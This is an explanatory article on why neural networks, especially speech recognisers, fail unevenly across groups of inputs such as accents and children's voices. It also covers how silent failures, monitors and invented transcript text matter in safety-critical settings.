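# Why neural networks fail unevenly across inputs, and why silent failure matters in safety-critical systems

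## Average error, groups of inputs, and what makes a failure silent

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a recording or a camera image, into an answer, such as a transcript or the label "pedestrian". Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training the network on examples rather than by writing rules. Developers usually publish a network's accuracy as one figure, an average over a test set. That figure can be very good even if the network often fails on some kinds of input, such as children's voices or a road in low sun. The wrong answers mostly look just like the right ones. In a safety-critical system, where a mistake can injure someone, these failures are dangerous because the people and equipment that could step in get no sign that anything is wrong.

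### Training on an average

Training requires examples for which people already have the right answer, such as speech recordings with human transcripts. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss gives a number that is larger the worse its answers are. The training program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the average loss over the batch. It adjusts every weight accordingly, takes the next batch, and repeats the process many times. The average has no separate term for how well the network does on any particular kind of speaker.

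The mix of inputs a system meets, and how often each kind occurs, is its *input distribution*. A *group* is a subset of inputs that share a feature, such as one accent or one kind of weather. If every example belongs to exactly one of K groups, the average loss splits into a weighted sum:

average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K

Here p is a group's share of the examples and L is the average loss within that group. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic grading for school science answers, shows that the weight changes split in the same way, so a group's influence on the weights shrinks with its share of the data. The study's main concern was high-scoring answers from pupils still learning English, which made up less than 1% of the total.

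In a hypothetical speech recogniser, group A supplies 95% of the speech and has a 5% error rate, while group B supplies the other 5% and has a 35% error rate. The average error is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 35% = 6.5%, which would look respectable on a data sheet. Cutting A's error rate by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.95 points, 19 times as much as the 0.05 points from the same cut for B. Loss is a different number from error, but its average is weighted the same way.

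Training still responds to B's mistakes, which account for 1.75 of the 6.5 points, more than a quarter of the total from a twentieth of the speech. Any change that helps B without hurting A lowers the average. But both groups depend on the same weights, so a change that helps B can hurt A. If different weights lowered B's error to 15% and raised A's to 6.5%, B's speakers would see fewer than half as many mistakes, but the average would rise to about 6.9%. Training would treat this network as worse because it is measured by average error.

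*Worst-group error*, the error rate in the group where the system does worst, reverses the ranking of the two settings, at 35% against 15%. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) is an early statement of the problem in these terms. It starts from speech recognisers that have high overall accuracy but systematically high errors on minority accents, and proposes controlling the largest group loss instead of the average.

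They also pointed out that the gap can widen with retraining, because badly served users leave and the next version of the network trains on even less of their speech. In one of their simulated examples, two groups start out equal in size and accuracy, but small random differences grow until one group has almost vanished from the data after 500 rounds of retraining. The simulation assumes a rate at which users leave, so it doesn't show how fast real users give up on a product.

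*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof about the model with the lowest average loss in a fixed family, measured on the whole population. Any other model in the family with different group losses must be worse for at least one group. If it were better for some group and no worse for the others, its weighted average loss would be lower, which is impossible. A developer who had the best model therefore could not switch to another in the family to improve group B without hurting some other group. But a real network is trained on a finite set of recordings and is not that best model, so more or better data can still help B without hurting A.

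### Three reasons for a high group error

Whether more data would help depends on why B's error is high. B may have too few examples, its inputs may be inherently harder, or the inputs the network receives in use may differ from its training data.

Differences between languages show the effect of *few examples*. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. Its average error, counted in characters rather than words, was 3.1% for the 249 languages with over 50 hours of transcribed training speech and 18.0% for the 546 with under 10 hours. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced the Whisper recogniser, found that *word error rate* (WER) halved across languages for every sixteenfold increase in training data. WER is the number of words wrongly substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words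 actually spoken. At that rate, reducing WER from 32% to 8% takes 256 times as much speech, which may not exist for a small language. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean all had higher error rates than their hours of training speech predicted, possibly because they have little in common with the Indo-European languages that made up most of the data.

Other inputs are *harder in themselves*, for people as well as machines. Comparing people with machines on two old test sets of English telephone calls shows how one might separate this cause from the others. Switchboard contains calls between strangers, while the calls in CallHome are between friends and relatives, who talk more casually. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, compared their recogniser with professional transcribers on both. The best transcriber's WER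 rose from 5.1% on Switchboard to 6.8% on CallHome, an increase of 1.7 points, while the machine's rose from 5.5% to 10.3%, an increase of 4.8 points. The training data probably explains much of the machine's larger increase, since only 15 of roughly 1,975 hours came from CallHome. The machine's Switchboard WER was also artificially low, because 36 of the 40 test speakers appeared in its training data.

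The answer depends heavily on which human transcribers are used for comparison. A few months earlier, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) had reported error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers on the same two sets. By those figures, the difficulty of the calls would explain the machine's whole decline. But those transcribers were doing their normal weekly work. The transcribers in the later study listened to the audio three or four times before a senior colleague checked the result, and they omitted far fewer words. Their error rate is the better guide to what a listener can recover from the recording.

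In prediction tasks, the difficulty can lie in information that nobody recorded. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used simpler statistical models than neural networks, but their method carries over. They retrained a model on larger and larger samples and plotted the error for each group. Such curves typically fall towards a floor:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

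where n is the number of examples, α and β describe how the error falls, and δ is the floor. A group whose curve is still falling needs more examples. A group whose curve has flattened at a high level needs something else, such as extra measurements or a model that suits it better. When they predicted who earned over $50,000, going from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%, yet the fitted curves still left a gap of about four points with unlimited data. Small groups don't always do worst, either. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, White patients made up 70.8% of the data and did not get the most accurate predictions. Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error of all.

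*Distribution shift* is a difference between a network's training inputs and the inputs it meets in use. It can be just a change in how common each group of inputs is. If the invented recogniser goes on sale in a region where half the speakers belong to group B, its average error becomes 20%, even though its weights are unchanged. The inputs can also be of a new kind. The Whisper paper compared its model with an older one, wav2vec 2.0, trained on a collection of audiobook readings called LibriSpeech. On clean audiobook speech, which resembled the older model's training data, both had an error rate of 2.7%. Over thirteen other test sets, which included phone calls and meetings, the older model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Sometimes a shift causes errors because the network relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not everywhere the system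 operates.

In practice these causes occur together, as they do in the recognition of children's speech. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used recognisers. Their average error on clean read speech in four languages was 5.7%, but on English-speaking children the individual systems ranged from 18.2% to 29.4%. Human listeners averaged 4.7% on the whole benchmark. Although that figure isn't for the children alone, it suggests that the recordings don't explain most of the gap. Working-age adults dominate the usual training collections, so children have few training examples and make up a larger share of speakers in use than in training. Testing only on computer-generated child voices would have missed the problem, because Whisper's error was 3.7% on those voices and 21.7% on real children reading the same sentences.

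### When a failure is silent

A recogniser that gets a fifth of a child's words wrong still produces a tidy transcript, with no sign of which words are wrong. Ordinary software can fail this way too. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) sorted failures by whether the program detects them and whether the user does. A program that looks up a city's ZIP code may crash, which the user notices even though the program has detected nothing. It may show an error message, in which case the program has detected the problem and told the user. Or it may return a valid ZIP code for a different city, and then neither the program nor an ordinary user has any sign of trouble.

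Many neural networks can also signal a problem through a *confidence score*, a number attached to an answer that people often read as the probability that the answer is right. A system can then pass low-scoring answers to a person. This works only if the score drops when the answers get worse, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) reports that speech recognisers trained on clean speech often gave high scores to their mistakes on noisy speech.

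Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, define the term by the output: a confident wrong answer with no crash, exception or error code. For safety it is more useful to look at the whole system. A *silent failure*, in this wider sense, is a wrong output that nothing flags in time for a person or another part of the system to act. (Engineers also speak of "fail-silent" parts, and mean nearly the opposite. As *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) explains, a fail-silent part stops giving output when it fails.)

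On the wider definition, the same wrong word can be a silent failure in one hospital and harmless in another, depending on whether anyone checks the draft. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* examined 217 notes that doctors had dictated. The error rate was 7.4% in the software's drafts, 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist had reviewed them, and 0.3% in the versions the doctors signed. Most of the software's mistakes were therefore corrected before the notes were signed. In a clinic that filed the drafts unread, all of those mistakes would have entered the record unnoticed. The errors that remained in the signed notes had got past both the transcriptionist and the doctor, and about 6% of them were clinically significant.

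A later software step can also serve as the check. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* used simulated visits to test software that transcribes medical consultations and drafts the notes. Four of the platforms made an average of 13.9 errors per transcript, but only 19.5% of those carried over into the note. The summarising step also caused problems, since most of the errors in the finished notes were omissions. Omissions are hard to catch later because nothing on the page reveals them to a reader who wasn't in the room.

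Yang and Wang tested a more deliberate check, called a *runtime monitor*, on a simulated car. A runtime monitor runs beside a network and raises an alarm when the network's output should not be trusted. The car's network had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres, with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, it broke this requirement 31 times and gave no internal sign of it. The researchers then added the monitor, which flagged 29 of the 31 failures. In the other two, the network had labelled the pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that. The monitor therefore reduced the number of silent failures from 31 to two without any change to the network. The ratio deserves some caution, because the monitor checked the same rule that the researchers used to count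 failures. On a real street, there would also be dangers that no rule covered.

An alarm also has to come early enough for a *fallback*, such as braking or handing control to a person. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented incidents with AI systems and classed 19 as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Among the safety and compliance incidents, the median time to detection was 72 hours. That may be soon enough to correct a medical record, but it is too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The 19 in 36 isn't a general rate, because the collection holds only incidents with documented harm and can't include failures that nobody discovered.

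An alarm based on average error can stay off while a small group's error rises sharply. Suppose the makers of the invented recogniser set an alarm to go off when its average error reaches 8%. If group A's error stays the same, group B's can climb from 35% to 65% before the alarm goes off.

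## Speech recognition and accents

The invented recogniser had a 35% error rate for group B. In 2020, researchers tested recognisers from five large companies and found the same average error rate for recordings of Black Americans, compared with 19% for white Americans. Researchers have since studied how much of that gap comes from the accent itself and whether newer systems have narrowed it.

### Counting the errors

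To compute word error rate (WER), a scoring program aligns the recogniser's transcript with a human one and finds the fewest word changes that would turn one into the other.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Vietnamese speaker of English who read out "without a doubt some of them have dinner engagements". Meta's MMS recogniser transcribed this as "wit dou a doubt some of them hapdiner engagements". It substituted "wit" for "without", inserted "dou", substituted "hapdiner" for "have" and deleted "dinner". Four errors in nine words give a word error rate of 44%. OpenAI's Whisper got every word right.

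Word error rate (WER) weights all words equally. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) point out in *Beyond WER* that writing "is" for "was" counts as much as garbling Agatha Christie's name. WER also doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the mistake. Readers would notice "hapdiner", but when "tea break" becomes "the break", another of their examples, the sentence may still read well, and the error is silent unless someone remembers what the speaker said.

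### Black and white speakers in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. Microsoft's system performed best overall, with a word error rate (WER) of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. The study also found that 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, defined as those with a WER above 50%, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' snippets.

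Recognisers of that period generally had an acoustic model, which worked out which speech sounds a recording probably contained, and a language model, which estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which was failing. Vocabulary didn't seem to be the problem, since 98 to 99% of the words each group spoke appeared somewhere in the systems' transcripts. They couldn't inspect the companies' language models, so they tested three public ones, including GPT-2. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better on average, though they did badly on some features of African American English grammar, such as the missing "is" in "he a pastor".

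In their most direct test, Koenecke and colleagues compared error rates on 206 identical phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and about the same age had both said. The error rates for Black speakers were about twice as high in all five systems. Microsoft's were 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. Because the wording was identical, grammar and vocabulary couldn't explain the difference. The researchers concluded that the acoustic models performed badly on the pronunciation and rhythm of African American English, probably because the training recordings included too few Black speakers, though they did not test whether the recordings were the cause.

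### How much of the gap comes from the recordings?

Comparing identical phrases removes differences in wording but not in recording. The Black speakers' interviews came from a collection called CORAAL and the white speakers' from a separate project in California. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) pointed out in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* that CORAAL itself includes recordings made on both old and new equipment. Its interviews from Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, were digitised from magnetic tape.

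Princeville had the highest median error rate in the 2020 study, at 38%, compared with 31% in Washington, DC, and 20% in Rochester, New York. Rochester's rate was close to those of the two Californian sites, at 18% and 15%. Koenecke and colleagues attributed this order to dialect after counting features of African American English in a sample of snippets from each place. They found 0.19 features per word in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester. But if Princeville also has poor recordings, these counts can't show whether dialect or recording quality caused its higher error rate.

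Li and colleagues describe a problem they call "confounding by provenance", meaning that where a recording comes from affects both the accent and the sound quality. They roughly separated the two by comparing the tapes with a documentary film about Princeville, which contains similar interviews with residents, made with professional equipment. Whisper's word error rate was 56% on the tapes and 29% on 316 utterances from the film.

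If better equipment had cut the 2020 systems' errors in the same proportion, Princeville's median would have fallen from 38% to about 20%, within two points of the Californian city of Sacramento. The tapes would then explain nearly all of the town's gap. This probably overstates the tapes' effect, because the people in the film were not the people on the tapes, and film-makers tend to keep passages that an audience can follow. Li and colleagues also had no white speakers to compare, and they found that Princeville's interviews differed in wording too. Small language models they trained on the other locations mostly predicted the Princeville transcripts worst.

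A cleaner test records both groups in the same way. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this with speakers from Washington State and found average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) used comparable recordings of role-played phone calls and found average error rates across twelve models of 10.1% for African American English and 7.1% for general American English. The higher error rate exceeded the lower by about 33% in the first test and 42% in the second, compared with 84% in 2020.

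These studies used different systems, speakers and tasks, so the drop doesn't measure how much the tapes contributed. Nine of the ten African American speakers in the call-centre test were women, and the 2020 systems had a lower error rate for Black women (30%) than for Black men (41%). A gap still remains when the recordings are comparable, but the nearly doubled error rate in the 2020 study probably overstates the effect of dialect alone.

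### Which sounds go wrong

Scott and colleagues also tried to trace errors to particular sounds. Sixteen people, four from each of four ethnic groups, read a list of words in the frame "write ... today". The researchers ran the recordings through the 2022 versions of Apple's, Amazon's, Google's and IBM's systems. Linguists had marked eleven features of pronunciation, so the team could check which ones coincided with transcription errors.

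Two vowel patterns stood out for the Black speakers. Many Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, and a recogniser trained mainly on their speech may not reliably tell the two vowels apart. When speakers kept them distinct, the systems sometimes wrote "cot" for "caught". Other speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, and the systems sometimes chose the wrong word. A third pattern, the loss of a final consonant, as when "next" came out as "neck", mattered more for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people. Most of these errors are ordinary English words that a spell-checker would accept.

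The evidence that these sounds explain the gap is thin. Across all four systems, the three patterns coincided with 36 of the Black speakers' roughly 6,300 errors. White speakers kept "cot" and "caught" apart almost as often. IBM's system had the same error rate, 21%, for both groups, so it had no gap to explain. The study does show that different sounds can accompany similar error rates. Yakama speakers had an average word error rate of 21%, about the same as the Black speakers, but none of their errors involved the "cot" and "caught" distinction.

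In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tried to reduce accent-related errors by weakening the traces of accent inside a version of wav2vec 2.0, the older recogniser trained on audiobooks. He halved the strength of the internal signals that best distinguished seven accents. Average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-recognised accents rose from 21.3 to 21.7 points. These increases are too small to prove harm, but there was no sign of a benefit. This is probably because the acoustic details that identify an accent also help to tell words apart.

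### Sixteen systems over four years

The tests described so far each measured the gap at one point in time. To find out whether it has narrowed, Metzger and colleagues ran 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight datasets from four collections of accented English. The recognisers came from Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google. In some of the collections, people read aloud set sentences or passages from *The Little Prince*, and in one they described a series of pictures in their own words. None of the development teams had used these datasets in their published tests, so they probably didn't tune their systems to them.

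For each dataset, the researchers compared the accent that had the highest average word error rate (WER) across all the systems with a standard accent, which was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in the eighth. The gap between the two WERs, averaged over the four years, ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English in the readings from *The Little Prince*.

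To look for a trend, they calculated the rank correlation between release order and gap size, where −1 would mean the gap shrank with every release and 0 would mean no trend. Only two of the eight datasets showed a statistically significant decline. One was the collection of accents from Britain and Ireland (−0.75), but its gap grew again with each of the last few releases, returning to the four-year average with the newest system. The other was a set of sentences read aloud by students from six language backgrounds (−0.60). Even the system that did best on Vietnamese English in that set had a gap of 10 points.

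The other six results are weaker evidence of a lack of progress than they seem. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant, so slow or uneven improvement could go undetected.

A second measure, *mean degradation*, is the average increase in WER across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse than the earlier one. The researchers calculated it separately for each accent. Suppose three successive systems have error rates of 20%, 30% and 25%. The second is 10 points worse than the first, and the third is 5 points worse than the first. The third is better than the second, so that pair is excluded, and the mean degradation is 7.5 points.

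Mean degradation was higher for the selected minority accent than for the standard one in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. The largest difference was in short sentences read aloud, where mean degradation was 14.1 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 for speakers of mainstream US English. In the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same paragraph, mean degradation was almost equal, at 11.7 points for the minority accent and 11.6 for the standard one.

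Part of this contrast follows from the arithmetic. If a later system makes 50% more errors for everyone, an accent with a 4% error rate goes to 6% and an accent with a 20% error rate goes to 30%. The mean degradation is 2 percentage points for the first and 10 for the second, although both rose by the same proportion. The measure also ignores every improvement, so it can't show whether a group is better off overall. It does capture the risk to someone who switches systems, and a bad switch leads to more misrecognized words for a speaker with a minority accent.

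The study's most striking result is a 65-point rise in WER for Nkore speakers between the second version of OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS, the next system by release date. Because these are different companies' products, the rise doesn't mean that an update made either one worse. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and its developers reported that Whisper beat it on some standard tests. The increase didn't last, as Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, had a WER only 3.1 points higher than the first version of Whisper on the same Nkore recordings.

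Choosing the worst accent for the comparison also inflates the gaps. One of the collections has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five for each. In groups that small, the highest average error rate may come from one person who mumbles or has a poor microphone. The standard accent can have even fewer speakers. The original collection of picture descriptions had no native speaker, so one of the researchers recorded a single sample to represent mainstream US English.

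The study also helps explain how developers miss such setbacks. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the developers' own technical reports. Only 12 used a set that explicitly covered a variety of accents, while mainstream US English was always included. Some developers tested on a collection with varied accents but published only the overall average. One such collection, VoxPopuli, has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, so errors on the accented speech would barely change the average. A developer who relies on such tests has no warning when a new version gets worse for a small group.

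### More accents under comparable conditions

Beck and colleagues designed their call-centre test to avoid several of these weaknesses. They recruited 156 people with 14 accents of English to act out calls between customers and agents, and recorded 8 to 11 hours of speech for each accent. The recordings had never been public, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Averaged over twelve models, WER was lowest for Australian English, at 6.2%, and highest for Singaporean English, at 14.8%. Chinese, Scottish and Indian accents were close to 14%. In five of the twelve models, the gap between the best and worst accents was more than 10 percentage points.

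Beck and colleagues report that the relative gap between accents was unrelated to a model's average accuracy, and they conclude that a better average doesn't automatically make a model more robust to accents. In percentage points, however, more accurate models generally had smaller gaps, ranging from 6.4 points for the most accurate model to 23.7 for the least accurate. In every model, the WER for the worst accent was still more than twice the WER for the best.

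The test also included pairs of models from the same family. Comparing these is a fairer way to judge progress than comparing models from different companies. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Average WER | Best accent | Worst accent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9.2% | 5.3% | 12.4% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.3% | 4.7% | 11.1% | 6.4 |
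| Granite 2B | 13.3% | 6.4% | 19.1% | 12.7 |
| Granite 8B | 11.9% | 6.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 |
| Parakeet v2 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 7.0 |
| Parakeet v3 | 9.2% | 5.2% | 12.9% | 7.7 |
| Whisper Large v2 | 16.0% | 9.3% | 33.0% | 23.7 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 12.0 |

Making Granite four times as large lowered the average error rate but left the gap unchanged. The update to NVIDIA's Parakeet also lowered the average but slightly widened the gap. The Whisper update almost halved the gap, mainly because the error rate for Indian English fell from 33.0% to 11.9%. Yet the rate rose for seven of the 14 accents, including Mexican English (from 14.3% to 18.4%) and South African English (from 16.2% to 19.1%). A developer who looked only at the average would have seen a one-point improvement. The Whisper figures need some caution because they depended heavily on how the researchers divided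 the calls into segments. When people marked the segments by hand, the newer version's average was 10.7% instead of 15.0%.

In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine company systems and three of their own, and found that company updates did not always narrow the gaps between groups. The largest gap between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 points, compared with 16.1 between age groups. Most of the non-native adults were near-beginners in Dutch, so hesitant speech and grammar may have added to the effect of accent.

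For African accents, error rates are even further above those on the standard tests. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven openly available models with error rates between 1.4% and 2.4% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. On read speech from more than 100 African accents, ten of the models had error rates between 20% and 34%, and the eleventh reached 64%.

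Those two collections differ in more than accent. The African one includes clinical text, and nobody with another accent read the same sentences for comparison. NVIDIA's Parakeet had an error rate of 30% on the read speech but 11% on recorded conversations between African speakers. If accent alone caused the errors, the conversations should have been at least as hard. Unfamiliar words are probably part of the problem, since Parakeet's error rate was 42% on recordings full of African names.

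### Waiting for better systems, or training on the accent

Some developers expect larger models and more data to fix problems with accents as they improve recognition overall. The call-centre results partly support this, since the more accurate models had smaller gaps in percentage points. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10% for one accent and from 10% to 5% for another, the first group still has twice the error rate, but its speakers have gained more correctly recognised words.

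The alternative is to train on the accent itself. Husain and colleagues, who work for a language-learning company, compared the two approaches on English learners from three regions. They started from a model with 3 billion weights and trained a separate *adapter* for each region. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Training each one took 9,000 utterances and about six hours on a single graphics processor. The adapters cut WER from 11.0% to 6.0% for India, from 13.2% to 7.4% for Indonesia and from 16.8% to 10.0% for Latin America.

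A newer model with 30 billion weights and no regional training reached 7.1%, 8.4% and 11.8% in the three regions. General progress alone therefore accounted for about three-quarters or more of the improvement, though the small model with its adapter still did better in every region. That advantage may be partly artificial, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts for both training and testing, and an adapter could score better by learning Gemini's transcription style. The study also included no native speakers, so it can't show whether the gap between accents narrowed.

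The African benchmark has a similar result. Sahara V2, a recogniser trained on African English, had an error rate of 11.8% on the read speech, compared with 20.2% for the best general model. On the names, its error rate was 11.7% and Parakeet's was 42%. On the conversations, it was no better than Parakeet. Ashungafac and colleagues work for Intron, which makes Sahara. Intron also helped create the collections in the benchmark, so Sahara may have been trained on similar recordings.

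Targeted training can also narrow a measured gap between groups. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a program that recognises dialects to select suitable training speech. Further training on that speech cut WER for African American English by 7.7% and the gap with mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms. A small relative cut in one group's errors can produce a much larger relative cut in the gap. For instance, if the two groups had started at 20% and 16% and the second had not changed, the first would have fallen to about 18.5% and the gap from 4 points to about 2.5.

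The amount of training data may matter less than its relevance. Zhang and colleagues trained a Dutch recogniser on about 700 hours of speech and found it about as accurate as Whisper Large v2, which was trained on 680,000 hours, mostly in English. However, the Dutch recogniser also benefited from other data, because it took its acoustic features from a network already trained on a great deal of untranscribed speech in many languages.

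Accent-specific training can fail badly on recordings from other sources. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on the CORAAL interviews, its average WER on other parts of those interviews fell from 34% to 27%. On the Princeville film, its WER rose from 29% to 82%. Testing only on CORAAL would have made the retrained version look better. The retraining had included speech from Princeville, so the accent wasn't unfamiliar. The cause looks more like a distribution shift in the recordings.

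Adapters limit that kind of damage because the original weights remain available for everyone else. They also prevent a change that helps group B from hurting group A. But the system then has to choose the right adapter for each speaker, and a wrong choice could cause a new silent failure.

On this evidence, general progress accounts for much of the improvement, and targeted data adds the most where general models are weakest. Neither removes the need to measure each group separately, and remaining errors can still distort any system that uses the transcript. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates the quality of tutors' teaching from transcripts. The software rated the Black tutors' teaching higher than the white tutors' when it used human transcripts, but that advantage disappeared with automatic ones. A school that saw only the ratings would have had no reason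 to suspect the transcripts. Further training the recogniser on Black speech reduced its accuracy gap and the effect on the ratings but eliminated neither.

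## Transcripts containing words nobody said

The accent studies mostly counted words that a recogniser transcribed wrongly or dropped. Recognisers can also add phrases or whole sentences that nobody spoke, which researchers call *hallucination*. Readers can often tell from a garbled word that something went wrong, but an invented sentence can read better than the real speech around it.

### How a recogniser writes a sentence

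OpenAI's Whisper works on 30 seconds of sound at a time and pads anything shorter with silence. Software first measures how strong the sound is at each pitch from moment to moment. The *encoder*, the first half of the network, turns these measurements into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the sound in a way that helps tell words apart. The *decoder*, the second half, writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the features and the text so far to give every possible next token a probability. In the simplest set-up, the software adds the most probable token to the text and runs the decoder again, stopping when the most probable token is an end marker.

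The decoder learned these probabilities from recordings paired with transcripts, so they reflect both the sound and what usually comes next in written text. Suppose the transcript so far reads "thank you for". If the speaker clearly says "coming", the audio features make that the most probable next word. If the recording contains only a rustle of paper, the features don't make any particular word more likely, and the decoder may choose "watching" because it often follows "thank you for" in video captions. The decoder then uses the invented word when choosing the next one, so the sentence continues smoothly. The same feedback can produce a loop, in which each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely.

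Recognisers with a separate acoustic model have another way to handle the rustle. *LLMs and Speech* (2026) describes a design in which the acoustic model labels each slice of sound with a piece of text or a "blank". The recogniser then looks for the text with the highest score:

score = log p(text given the sound) + λ log p(text)

The second term comes from the language model, and engineers set its weight, λ. If the acoustic model labels the whole rustle as blank, the recogniser writes nothing. Zolkepli (2026) points out in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper's decoder can't write silence. It can only end the transcript, which it often fails to do.

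Acoustic models without a language model tend to make errors that look wrong, such as "hapdiner" from Meta's MMS. Older systems with a language model produced real words, but their errors usually sounded like what the speaker said, so a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins".

Surrounding text often helps a speech recogniser fill in a word that a cough covered. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the sound of a word or short phrase with silence and measured how far the probability of the right text fell. In six recent recognisers, that probability fell by half or less for 33% to 49% of the single words that the system had originally got right. For the fifth of words and phrases that depended least on their own sound, the recognisers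 still wrote about 80% correctly after that sound was removed. Neighbouring sounds may have supplied part of the answer, so this doesn't prove that the words came from text habits alone. But when a recogniser fills in a word, a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether anyone said it.

### "Careless Whisper"

In the best-known measurement of invented text, made in 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed everything twice. They then hand-checked the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than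 the speaker had said.

Researchers confirmed that Whisper had invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of those tested. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got this roughly right and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." On a second run, it added an instruction about egg wash instead. The true rate was probably higher, because the method compared two runs and missed any invention that was identical in both.

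The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false authority, such as a fake website address, in 8%. In one transcript, a remark about a boy taking an umbrella turned into a story about a "terror knife" and several killings.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's. This gap remained when the researchers matched the groups by age, education and other traits. Pauses may explain part of the difference, since 41% of the average aphasia recording contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that included both aphasia and the voiceless share of each recording, a larger voiceless share predicted more invented text, while the link with aphasia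 fell just short of statistical significance. But pauses can't explain all of it, because recordings with invented text were only slightly more voiceless on average than the rest, at 29% against 26%.

OpenAI updated Whisper in November 2023, and a month later only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Chance can explain little of the drop, because these recordings had produced invented text in 312 of 374 transcripts that spring. Some decline was likely even without the update, because the researchers had selected recordings that had already failed. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text on the same recordings. That comparison favours the competitors, because nobody had searched for recordings on which those services failed.

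### What newer models changed

Later versions of Whisper still write over silence. Zolkepli tested three on audio without speech, where the right transcript is empty:

| Audio | Large-v2 | Large-v3 | Large-v3 turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone (42 clips) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music (600 clips) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds (1,168 clips) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

The percentages are the share of clips for which the model wrote words. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which large-v3's rate on audio without speech was 40.3%, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of clips and the way of counting.

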